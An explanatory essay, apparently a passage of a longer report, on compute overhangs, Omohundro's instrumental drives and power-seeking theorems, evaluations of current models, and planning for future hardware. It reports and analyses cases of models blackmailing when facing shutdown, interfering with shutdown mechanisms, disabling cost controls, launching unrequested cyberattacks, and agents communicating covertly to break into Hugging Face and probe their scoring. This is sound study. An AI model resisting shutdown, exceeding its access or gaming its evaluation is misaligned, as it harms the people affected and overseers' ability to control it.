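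Salamon (2011) expected an overhang to make AI faster as well as more numerous, since a program, unlike a brain, can move to a faster machine. Present chips are better suited to running more copies than to running each copy faster. DeepSeek-V3 must read 37 gigabytes of parameters from memory for each word-piece it generates. Three of the top chips of 2025, reading in parallel, could do that about 620 times per second. Even if nothing else slowed it down, one copy on those chips would run only about 30 times as fast as the copies in the calculation above. Such an overhang is therefore most useful for work that divides easily, like the financial analysis in the tests of agent teams, and much less useful for work where each step depends on the last.

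### A sudden jump or a gradual rise

An overhang can also build up while researchers are still looking for the right software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the argument that cheap brain-level hardware would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives their reasons for doubting it. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved to match. They suggested that progress depends on rare insights that must come one after another, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

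If that is right, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing insight. At 49% a year, a ten-year delay would let the same money run 54 times as many copies when the program first works, and a 20-year delay about 2,900 times as many. The copies could then work on better AI, and progress could suddenly become very fast. Few people would be prepared, because the years before would have looked disappointing.

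If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as a leading project can afford the hardware to run it. It will take up most of the largest machine available, leaving little room for more copies, and further progress will require more hardware. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected human-level AI to arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late.

Developments since 2010 fit the early, gradual case better. The amount of computing developers use for training has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, so cheap hardware has not sat unused for lack of an idea. When chips are as scarce as they were in 2026, running a new program means taking chips from other work, though a developer with a very valuable program could outbid other users.

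But with present methods, training the AI requires the largest machine, whereas the gradual case assumes that running it does. Once training ends, the same chips can run hundreds of thousands of copies, so a large number of copies can appear suddenly even if the best model's abilities have grown gradually.

People disagree about what those copies could do for AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do this research by itself, developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers could improve the software without waiting for new chips.

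They would still have to test their ideas, however, and experiments need computing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another Forethought report, includes this in its model of software progress. The amount of thinking grows as the software improves, but the computing available for experiments stays fixed. How much this slows progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they combine like this:

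speed of progress = researchers^0.6 × computing for experiments^0.4

A thousand times as many researchers with the same computing would make progress 63 times as fast. If running them took half the chips away from experiments, progress would be 48 times as fast. If instead every idea needed a fixed amount of testing and the chips were already busy, extra researchers could help only by choosing better ideas to test.

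Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for slow software progress also weakens their case for a sudden jump. If ten times as many human researchers can't do ten years' work in one, a million copies of an AI may run into the same limit. They would avoid it only if they were better than people at finding the missing insights, or if each copy could complete the necessary sequence of steps much faster than a person. With present hardware, it is far easier to run more copies than to make each one that fast.

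## How such systems can be expected to behave

When a developer runs hundreds of thousands of copies of one system, every copy has the same faults, so it would help to know about them in advance. Omohundro thinks designers can predict them even in the self-improving systems near the end of his progression, which look the hardest to predict because a system that a designer understands today may have rewritten itself by tomorrow. He expects self-improvement to push all of these systems toward the same way of making decisions.

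### Why behavior might be predictable in advance

His argument comes from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a theory of rational choice that later writers extended. The theory's main theorem says that an agent should act as if it were maximizing expected utility, the total that a fully rational system calculates for each action. An agent that does not can lose resources and get nothing it values in return.

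Suppose a system prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If it pays a dollar for each move to a place it prefers, after three moves it will be back where it started and will have lost three dollars.

People have many inconsistencies of this kind. Evolution removes only those that competitors already exploit, but a self-improving system could look for any that someone might exploit later. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, therefore expects such systems to state their goals as explicit utility functions and to behave almost like the rational agents in economics textbooks. He thinks the economic theory of rational agents will describe advanced AI very well, although it describes people poorly.

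The predictions in this section do not cover individual actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare the situation to playing against a very strong chess program. You can't tell where it will move next, but you can be almost certain it will win.

### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. The robot compares its available actions and takes the one that leads to the most wins. Nobody has programmed it to protect itself or to acquire anything.

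If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so any action that keeps it plugged in leads to more wins than letting the person unplug it. If the person keeps trying, stopping them permanently may lead to even more wins.

The owner might instead try to change the robot's goal so that it also plays checkers. The robot would then spend less time on chess. Because it judges the change by its present goal, it would resist, and it would not make the change itself either.

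Improving its own program, by contrast, can help the robot win more games over time. Say it plays ten games a day and wins six. If it stops playing for a week to rewrite its program, it misses 42 wins. If it then wins seven games a day, it makes up the loss in six weeks and is ahead from then on. The owner could block its access to its own code, but Omohundro expects a capable system to get around the barrier, for instance by building a second program to do the calculations that the first one can't.

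More computers would help a chess-playing system play better, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines. If its goal counts games won by copies of itself, it also has a reason to make copies. Money would buy it chess books and computing power, and nothing in its goal rules out robbing people at cash machines. Omohundro compares such a system to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

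### The four groups of drives

Achieving almost any goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy, so systems with very different goals have reasons to do similar things. Omohundro calls these basic drives and sorts them into self-protection, acquisition, efficiency and creativity.

To protect itself from losing resources, a system can strengthen its hardware, store important information in several places and spread out so that one accident can't destroy it. How strongly it would protect a particular machine depends on the exact wording of its goal. A robot that values only chess games played by its original program on its original hardware could no longer advance its goal if that machine broke. A robot that values good chess played by anyone might even give its own resources to a better player, if it were convinced that the other player was equally committed to that goal.

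The utility function needs the most protection, because a system with a different one would work toward different ends. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A system with very few resources might delete the parts of its utility function that cover rare situations, to save memory. A system under threat might add a desire for revenge, to deter attackers who know about it.

Systems can also fail by manipulating their own measures of success. Suppose the chess robot's designers define its goal as maximizing the win count stored in a memory register. The robot can then raise the count without playing. Omohundro's solution is to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

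Acquisition means gaining more resources, including information. Acquiring resources early benefits a system because it can use them for longer. When someone else owns a resource, the system may trade for it or steal it, depending on which leaves it better off. Omohundro expects even a system with no morals to behave well in a society where the punishment for theft reliably outweighs what the thief could gain.

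Efficiency means getting more from the resources a system already has, for example through faster algorithms or hardware that uses less energy. Creativity means finding new ways to turn resources into whatever the system values. Omohundro focuses on the other three groups because he thinks they cause the biggest problems.

No real system can calculate the best action every time, but he expects the drives to be almost as strong in systems of limited rationality. His evidence is that insects avoid predators expertly even though their responses are fixed. An insect does not have to understand why staying alive is useful, because evolution has selected the responses that keep it alive.

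The comparison is imperfect, however, because evolution selects for survival itself, whereas engineers select for usefulness to a customer. A simple machine shaped by engineers will protect itself only as far as that helps the customer, as a laptop does when it shuts down before it overheats.

### What the argument assumes

An ordinary chess program does not resist when its user closes it, even if it plays better than any person. It evaluates only positions on the board, and its only actions are chess moves. A system has to meet three conditions for the drives to appear, and this program does not meet them.

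First, the system needs a goal that stays the same over time and reaches beyond the current task. A robot whose goal covers only the current game has no reason to stay on once the game is over. Second, as Omohundro says, it needs at least some ability to model the effects of its actions. It also has to foresee what happens if someone switches it off. Third, it must be able to take actions that affect its own future, such as copying its files or blocking a shutdown command.

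The economic argument can also be disputed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, but doubts that optimization must produce such an agent. In the example of the three cities, a system could also avoid the loss by refusing to pay for a third move.

### The theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the world into regions and give the agent a utility for the final state of each. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. They prove that the agent will still take resources from such a region whenever those resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could.

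Their example is a world made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose it values each 1 in region A, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to region H, which starts as 1010. If it leaves H alone, it has to destroy two bits of A to flip the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it destroys all four bits of H, it can turn A into 1111.

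People living in H would lose everything, although the agent has nothing against them. Caring about them a little would not save H. The agent gains two points by using H's bits, so it will take some of them unless the state of H is worth at least two points to it. Likewise, the agent trades with the people in H only while trade gains it more than taking what they have would.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy, which no real program can do. The agent is also not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely.

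Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied shutdown more directly. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each one, with later rewards counting for less. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, taken over many possible goals:

power of s = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average over goals of (best total reward starting from s − reward in s itself)

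Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values future rewards. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which it can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With nine states to choose from, power rises to 9/10.

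Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, the best behavior keeps options open. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and settle in either room A or room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four.

The theorem applies only to agents that already behave optimally, and it counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely developers are to produce them. A developer who rewards an assistant for stopping on command is choosing among the six assignments deliberately, not at random.

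### How strong is the convergence?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also starts from random goals but reaches a weaker conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about her desires. In a single choice between two actions with different consequences, she is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, if she only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

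Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or lead to more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. She takes the first only if she likes it best of the ten, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

But a preference for more choices is not the same as a drive to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. If her desires are chosen at random, she is more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option, because roulette can lead to more choices.

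This result depends on drawing Sia's desires at random for each possible world separately, as he does, so that we can't infer how much she values one world from how much she values another, however similar. Real goals are rarely like that. An agent that wants paperclips prefers a world with a million of them to one with a thousand, whatever else differs, and a factory helps it in nearly all of these worlds. Random, separate draws remove much of the regularity that makes resources useful.

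Tarsney takes a position between Gallow and Omohundro. He shows that power is useful for most goals in a precise sense, but also that we often can't rank an agent's options by power. For example, money and political influence are both forms of power, and which helps more depends on the goal. He expects power-seeking to be easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, because such control helps with nearly any goal.

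An agent may not pursue power even if power is useful to it. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that an AI would value power enough to override everything else it cares about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that an agent may find survival useful and still give it up for something it values more.

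Thorstad also questions the counting in Turner's theorem. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent only counts sheep. The theorem would then imply that most agents choose to enter that network. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as equivalent to being off, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

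*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent fails by its own standards if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but not if it has already dropped the goal. Omohundro would answer that the agent decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one. He compares the agent to a person who refuses crack cocaine because of what they value now, even though they might be blissful as an addict.

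These objections weaken the claim that nearly every advanced system would be dangerous, but they matter less for a system trained to pursue a demanding goal over a long period. Whether companies will build such systems depends partly on commercial incentives.

### AI as a service, and language models

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that companies can supply advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources, then delivers its result and stops. One might design a circuit and another test it, with a person deciding what to do next. Once a translation service has delivered its translation, preventing a shutdown would not help it do its task.

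According to a summary, the model in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* suggests that advanced AI need not seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction. One such pressure is cost, because a person who must approve every step slows the work and needs a salary. Tarsney expects developers to choose increasingly independent systems because these can replace human labor. Demand for agents helped raise chip rents in 2026, which supports his expectation.

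Language models are not built as utility maximizers, and no part of the program contains an explicit list of outcomes and their values. Developers first train them to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that theories of instrumental convergence mainly address agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

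Thorstad adds that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do with tools. Many developers now also train models on long tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards success. This makes the models more like the agents in the theory, but it still does not give them an explicit utility function.

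Language models could also show self-protective behavior for a reason that Omohundro did not consider. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that they learn it from training text, which is full of descriptions of people trying to stay alive. If so, even a model that does little planning would show the behavior, and designers might be able to reduce it by changing the training data.

### What tests of current models have found

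Early tests simply asked models questions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models trained more on human ratings more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown.

Later tests gave models tasks to carry out. In a study published by Anthropic in 2025, Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated workplaces. The models faced imminent shutdown and could read compromising information about the engineer responsible. Some resorted to blackmail. However, the setup came close to prompting blackmail, and the models behaved differently depending on whether they judged the scenario to be a test.

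In other experiments, models working on simple mathematics problems interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Omohundro's theory predicts this, because a model that is off can't finish its task. But a follow-up analysis found that unclear instructions explained much of the behavior. If a model is told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

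In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko designed a test to avoid these problems. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to save the results of a training run before a cost-control system ended it. It could export the results and request more time, or disable the cost controls. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from a different team without approval.

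Each task came in eight versions, and every model tried each version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Some of these were not violations, because two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut.

The rate varied widely between models. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, which made up about 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took it in only about 2% of theirs. Training must have a large influence on this tendency, because if it came simply from having goals, it should not vary this much between models doing the same tasks.

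The reason for taking the shortcut fits the theory better. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that a model could succeed only by breaking the rules, the rate of shortcuts rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models apparently responded to whether the shortcut was necessary, as an agent choosing means to an end would. Still, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to know why a model acted as it did, and some of the shortcuts do not correspond to any of Omohundro's drives.

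AISI found higher rates in a cybersecurity test, according to a September 2026 report by The Next Web. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures count completed attacks, so they combine a model's tendency to attack with its skill. The same figures could have resulted if both models had started attacks equally often and Astra had succeeded more often. The combined figure is what matters to the target of an attack. It suggests that a tendency to attack that does little harm in a weak model can become dangerous as models improve.

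### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

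METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, not stealing the answers. Their behavior partly fits Omohundro's theory. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face; they did it as a means to another end, and Omohundro would class both the information and the access to another company's machines as resources. They also cooperated on a large scale, which helps with many goals.

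The motive METR describes resembles that of Omohundro's robot with the register, which can gain more by studying how its wins are counted than by playing chess. This motive does not involve survival, protecting a goal or gathering resources for later use. A developer who trains agents by rewarding high scores may get agents that focus on the scoring itself, even if they have no lasting goal outside the test.

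The incident is also weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do the same. These agents were in a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was close to their assigned work. The 700 participants also exchanged messages, so they did not decide independently. A few agents may have started the attack and drawn in the rest, in which case preventing unsanctioned communication might have kept it much smaller.

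## Planning for hardware that does not exist yet

When computing gets cheaper every year, a designer has to decide whether to start a long job now or wait for better machines, and which parts of a system should be easy to change when those machines arrive. Astronomers and cryptographers faced these decisions before AI developers did, and some of the most useful rules come from those two fields.

### When to start a long job

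Suppose a research group has a fixed budget for a computer, and its calculation would take ten years on the best machine that money buys today. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed that such a group can finish sooner by waiting. If the job takes T years on today's machines, computing per dollar doubles every D years, and the group waits s years before it buys, the job ends after this many years:

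s + T × 2^(−s/D)

If a group waits to buy a faster machine, the total time to finish a job is the wait plus the running time on that machine. Each extra month of waiting shortens the run by a fixed percentage, about 3.3% if running time halves every 1.7 years. For a ten-year job, the first month of waiting therefore saves four months of running time. Once the run is down to about 30 months, another month of waiting saves only a month, so the group should buy.

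Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the exact point:

1 − T × (ln 2 ÷ D) × 2^(−s/D) = 0

T × 2^(−s/D) = D ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × D

The left side of the last line is the running time on the new machine. The group should therefore buy as soon as the job would take 1.44 doubling times, and start at once if it already takes less. With the 18-month doubling time that Gottbrath and colleagues assumed, the threshold is 26 months. Solving for s gives the best wait:

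s = 1.44 × D × ln(T ÷ (1.44 × D))

With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the ten-year job finishes soonest if it starts after a wait of just under three and a half years. The run then takes about two and a half years, so the job ends after 5.9 years instead of ten.

The group doesn't have to time its start precisely. The job ends after about 6.4 years whether the group waits two years or five. An error in the estimated doubling time also hardly changes the best wait. If the doubling time is 2.5 years, the best wait is 3.7 years, though the job then ends after 7.3 years.

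However, a much larger error is possible. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same rule but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computing stopped getting cheaper just after the group decided to wait, and it still waited the full time, the job would end after more than 13 years. The group can reduce this risk by checking every few months whether prices have fallen as expected.

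The rule applies only to work that faster machines speed up. Suppose the group also needs two years to write the program, collect the data and decide how to check the results. The job still ends after 5.9 years if the group does this while it waits for the machine, but after 7.9 years if it starts only when the machine arrives. The wait is therefore the best time to prepare. Faster machines also don't speed up deciding what an AI system should be allowed to do, so the prospect of cheaper computers is no reason to put off that decision.

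### The longest sensible training run

An AI developer often has a deadline instead of a fixed amount of work. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when such a developer should buy chips to get the most computation out of a fixed budget by the deadline. If computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the total is proportional to this:

e^(g × start) × (deadline − start)

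A later start gives better chips but less time to use them. Total computation is largest when the run lasts 1/g years, which is the same 1.44 doubling times as before because g equals ln 2 ÷ D. With Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years, the longest sensible run is about 3.55 years.

AI developers have other reasons to wait, because algorithms improve and budgets grow. These rates add up:

longest run = 1 ÷ (g for chips + g for algorithms + g for budgets)

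Sevilla and colleagues used 0.28 for chips, 0.54 for algorithms and 1.03 for budgets.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| All three, if the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |

The last figure is longer because a developer that can add chips can start with the money it has and buy more as money comes in, rather than wait for a larger budget. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* went further, arguing that a run in progress can benefit from new hardware and software nearly as much as a new run. The commenter thought new runs gain most from changes to the model's architecture and training data, which are hard to make halfway through.

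The formula affects developers even if they don't know it. If a developer trains a model for too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and still release a stronger model first. Practical problems also keep training runs short. Hardware failures kept Meta from training its OPT language model for more than a day or two without interruption.

Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster progress in algorithms, threefold a year, and estimated that the longest sensible training run is 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). It also found that runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which would bring them to that limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Once developers no longer gain by making runs longer, the computing used for training, which has grown about fivefold a year, would grow only about 3.6-fold.

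### Why rising rents can reverse the advice

Sevilla and colleagues expected companies that rent chips to wait even longer than those that buy them. If rents keep falling, the cheapest plan is to rent a very large number of chips for a short time just before the deadline.

In 2026 rents rose instead. A job needing a million H100 hours would have cost $1.7 million at the typical contract rate of October 2025 and $2.35 million at the March 2026 rate. A group with a finished simulation program would have paid $650,000 more by waiting those five months, so it should have started at once or at least signed a contract at the October rate.

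A company training an AI model could still have gained by waiting. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed by two-thirds each year, five months of progress would have cut the million hours to about 630,000, which would have cost $1.49 million at the March rate. The company would have saved about $210,000 if it could use the better algorithms and find chips to rent. Rents would have to triple in a year to cancel the progress in algorithms.

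A buyer should not wait if the price of computing is rising. If it rises by 20% a year and the group's budget is fixed, starting the ten-year job a year late makes it take 12 years, so it ends 13 years from now instead of 10.

### Security margins

Cryptographers have to plan for better hardware because attackers will get it. An encryption key is a secret number, and an attacker with a fast enough computer can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key loses one bit of security every time an attacker's computing power doubles.

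In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) recommended keys of at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They judged that 75 bits were enough against the strongest attackers of the day. They then added 14 bits to allow for growth in computing power, which doubles just over 13 times in 20 years if it doubles every 18 months.

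Designers have to include the security margin from the beginning, because an attacker can copy an encrypted message today and decrypt it in 20 years. Using a 128-bit key instead of a 40-bit key gives an attacker 2^88 times as many keys to try, yet encryption usually takes hardly any more computing.

A steady trend doesn't account for attackers who switch to a different kind of hardware. Blaze and colleagues found that a $200 programmable chip could test keys 1,000 times as fast as a personal computer at about a tenth of the cost. An attacker who switched from computers to these chips could test 10,000 times as many keys per dollar, the same gain as 20 years of Moore's law. Custom chips were better still, so Blaze and colleagues assumed that serious attackers would have them.

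In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul recommended key lengths for the following 20 to 30 years. They deliberately underestimated how much computing an attack would take, so that any error would make the keys too long instead of too short. They also stated each assumption as a number in their formulas, so a reader who expects faster progress can change it and recalculate.

### A setting that can rise with the hardware

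Passwords can't keep getting longer to keep up with faster hardware, because people won't memorize a new, longer one every few years. A well-designed website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled form that a computer can calculate from the password but can't turn back into it. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match.

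How long a stolen hashed password stays safe depends on how fast a thief can guess it. Unix's password-hashing program, crypt, ran 3.6 times per second on a 1977 computer. By 1999, a fast workstation with better software could run it 214,000 times per second. Thieves could guess nearly 60,000 times as fast, but passwords had not become harder to guess.

Provos and Mazières (1999), in *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, designed a replacement called bcrypt. Its slowest step repeats 2^cost times, where the site's administrator chooses the cost. Raising the cost from 6 to 7 doubles the repetitions from 64 to 128. Each guess then takes twice as much work, which cancels one doubling of the thief's computing power.

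Raising bcrypt's cost parameter by one doubles the work of guessing a password. It also doubles the site's work at each login, so the limit is how long users will wait. If they will wait one second, Provos and Mazières would have the site use most of that second for hashing, since a faster hash would only make guessing easier. Bcrypt stores the parameter with each hash, so the site can raise it for new passwords and still check old ones.

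*Bcrypt at 25* (Provos, 2023) reports that, at a cost setting of 5, a computer in 1999 could make 62.5 guesses per second and a graphics card in 2022 could make 184,000. That is between 11 and 12 doublings, so a site would have to raise the setting from 5 to 16 or 17 to slow a thief to the 1999 rate. The comparison is rough because the hardware and software both changed.

The site can't fully keep up with the thief without spending more. It checks passwords on ordinary processors, which have become only about 100 times as fast since 2000, while the thief has become almost 3,000 times as fast by switching to graphics cards. If the site tried to keep up, each login would take about 30 times as much of its processing capacity as in 1999.

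Bcrypt also uses about four kilobytes of memory, and administrators can't change that amount. Early graphics processors had so little fast memory that even four kilobytes per guess slowed them down, but newer ones have far more. Later schemes such as scrypt and Argon2 let administrators raise the memory requirement as well, so a thief needs more memory for each simultaneous guess.

Many companies used none of these schemes. In 2012, 13 years after the bcrypt paper, thieves stole about 117 million password hashes from LinkedIn. The company had made the hashes with an older method that graphics cards can run billions of times per second.

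### Which settings to leave open in an AI system

The same approach suits AI systems, whose designers also can't know what computing will cost in a few years. Suppose a company uses a language model to check invoices. It can keep the choice of model, the amount of computation per invoice and the spending limit in a settings file instead of writing them into the program. When a cheaper model appears, an employee changes the setting, tests the system on invoices with known errors and switches over if the results are good enough.

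Model size should be a separate setting because the best size can go up or down. As small models improve, the company may be able to use one on its own computers for routine invoices. If errors become more expensive, it may want a larger model for difficult invoices.

The spending limit should be in dollars. In the earlier example of a task worth $10, the best amount to spend on an attempt was 72 cents, regardless of the price of computing. If the company sets the limit in word-pieces instead and prices rise by 40%, it will spend about a dollar per attempt without anyone deciding to. A separate limit on word-pieces is still useful, because some models become less accurate when they reason for too long.

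Bcrypt's practice of saving the cost setting with each hash is also worth copying. If the company records which model and settings produced each answer, it can later find the invoices that a weaker model checked and have a better one recheck them.

### Designing around memory

If Nvidia's datacenter chips keep improving at the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a top chip in five years will do arithmetic about 11 times as fast as today's but have less than three times the memory capacity and bandwidth. A program that keeps both the arithmetic circuits and the memory connection of today's chip busy would have to do about four times as many operations per byte moved to or from memory to keep both busy on the new chip.

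Designers can prepare by writing programs that recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them, or that serve more users with each reading of the model's parameters. These changes may help little on today's chips, but they become more valuable as arithmetic gets cheaper relative to memory.

Demand for memory is also growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the longest context windows, the amounts of text that models can process at once, grow 30-fold a year. Models usually keep working data for all of this text in memory. A designer who expects users to supply whole archives should therefore plan for the system to search for relevant passages, instead of assuming that future chips will have enough memory for all the text.

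Designers have more choice of hardware when a system doesn't have to answer quickly. Moravec noted that time-lapse security cameras and automatic data libraries need a lot of memory but little speed. Similarly, an AI system that sorts documents overnight can use ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper than the memory on AI chips.

### Train on large machines, run on small ones

Moravec's plan to train robots on big computers at the factory and copy the results into modest machines also lets the designer decide the model's size and the training budget at different times. The machine that will run the system limits the model's size, and the designer can estimate that limit years ahead because memory grows slowly. The training budget depends on prices that are much harder to predict, but the designer can leave it open until shortly before training.

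Suppose a company wants to sell a home assistant in three years and expects customers to have machines with 32 gigabytes of fast memory. If it reserves a quarter of that for the user's text and other data, 24 gigabytes remain for the model. At 4 bits per parameter, that is enough for 48 billion parameters. The company can already design the rest of the product around a model of that size. If training turns out to be cheap, the company can train the model on more text without customers needing a larger machine.

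The two kinds of machine may also need different chips. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine can use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task. Deep Blue was 3,000 times as powerful at chess as at other tasks, for which it had only a thousand MIPS. Researchers often change their training methods, so they need chips they can reprogram. A specialized chip suits a finished model better if the model will run unchanged in millions of devices.

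### When it is better not to plan far ahead

Specialized chips also illustrate the risk of designing too early. Suppose a specialized chip would have ten times the price-performance of today's general-purpose chips, but takes three years to develop. If the price-performance of general-purpose chips doubles every 1.7 years, it will have risen 3.4-fold by then, and the specialized chip's advantage will have shrunk to about threefold. The advantage will be gone 5.6 years after development began. If developers have changed how their models work in the meantime, the chip may already be useless when it is released.

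The designers of Unix's password-hashing function, crypt, made a different kind of wrong guess. They relied on a weakness of existing computers by choosing a cipher that ordinary processors ran slowly because it constantly rearranged single bits. The cryptographer Eli Biham later found a way for software to avoid that work when encrypting many things at once. His method helped thieves testing millions of passwords, but not a site checking one login.

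Even a correct hardware forecast can't make up for a bad design. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that nearly all the failures they had seen came from faulty protocols or passwords, not from short keys. In one network, users could choose 14-character passwords, but the software split each password into two halves and encrypted them separately. If the characters were random letters and digits, guessing the halves separately took about 2^41 times fewer guesses than guessing the whole password. Computing power that doubles every 18 months would take about 60 years to give an attacker the same advantage.

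The waiting rule also leaves out the income lost while waiting for better hardware. A company could now launch a translation service that earns $100,000 a month and spends $40,000 of that on computing. If it waits a year for computing to become a third cheaper, it gives up $720,000 to save about $13,000 a month. If it rented chips, it could launch now and still get that saving later by moving to cheaper ones. The waiting rule fits a buyer who can afford only one machine and gets nothing of value until the whole job is done.

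Planning many years ahead makes most sense for parts that are hard to replace. A data center's building and power supply can outlast several generations of chips, so its owner has to guess how much power and cooling future chips will need. The owner of a robot may never be able to add memory to it. But a company that uses a language model over the internet can change models in an afternoon, so it has little reason to decide now which one it will use in five years.

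## Keeping systems safe when computing is plentiful

Safety research, like any other plan for future hardware, risks preparing for systems other than the ones that arrive. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects doubts of this kind. One is that nobody knows how human-level AI would work, which hampers research on making it safe. Another is that mathematical guarantees are impossible for systems that adapt, make mistakes and act in unpredictable surroundings.

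The first doubt has proved partly correct. In 2012, Omohundro expected AI systems to have explicit utility functions. Today's language models have none, so a method for checking or editing such functions could not be applied to them.

One reason to start early anyway is that some behavior may come from pursuing goals, whatever the system's design. If Omohundro's basic drives appear in any capable agent, researchers can study them before they know how the agent works. Another reason is that safe infrastructure takes a long time to build. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to prove the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system and only a small part of a computer's software.

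But the rule about waiting applies to the parts of this work that faster machines shorten. AI systems now write proofs that used to take specialists years, so a team that began a long manual proof in 2024 might have finished sooner by starting in 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA, a British research funding agency, moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for proof because frontier AI had progressed faster than the agency expected. Waiting helps little, however, with deciding what a system must never do.

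### Limits, proofs and safe fallbacks

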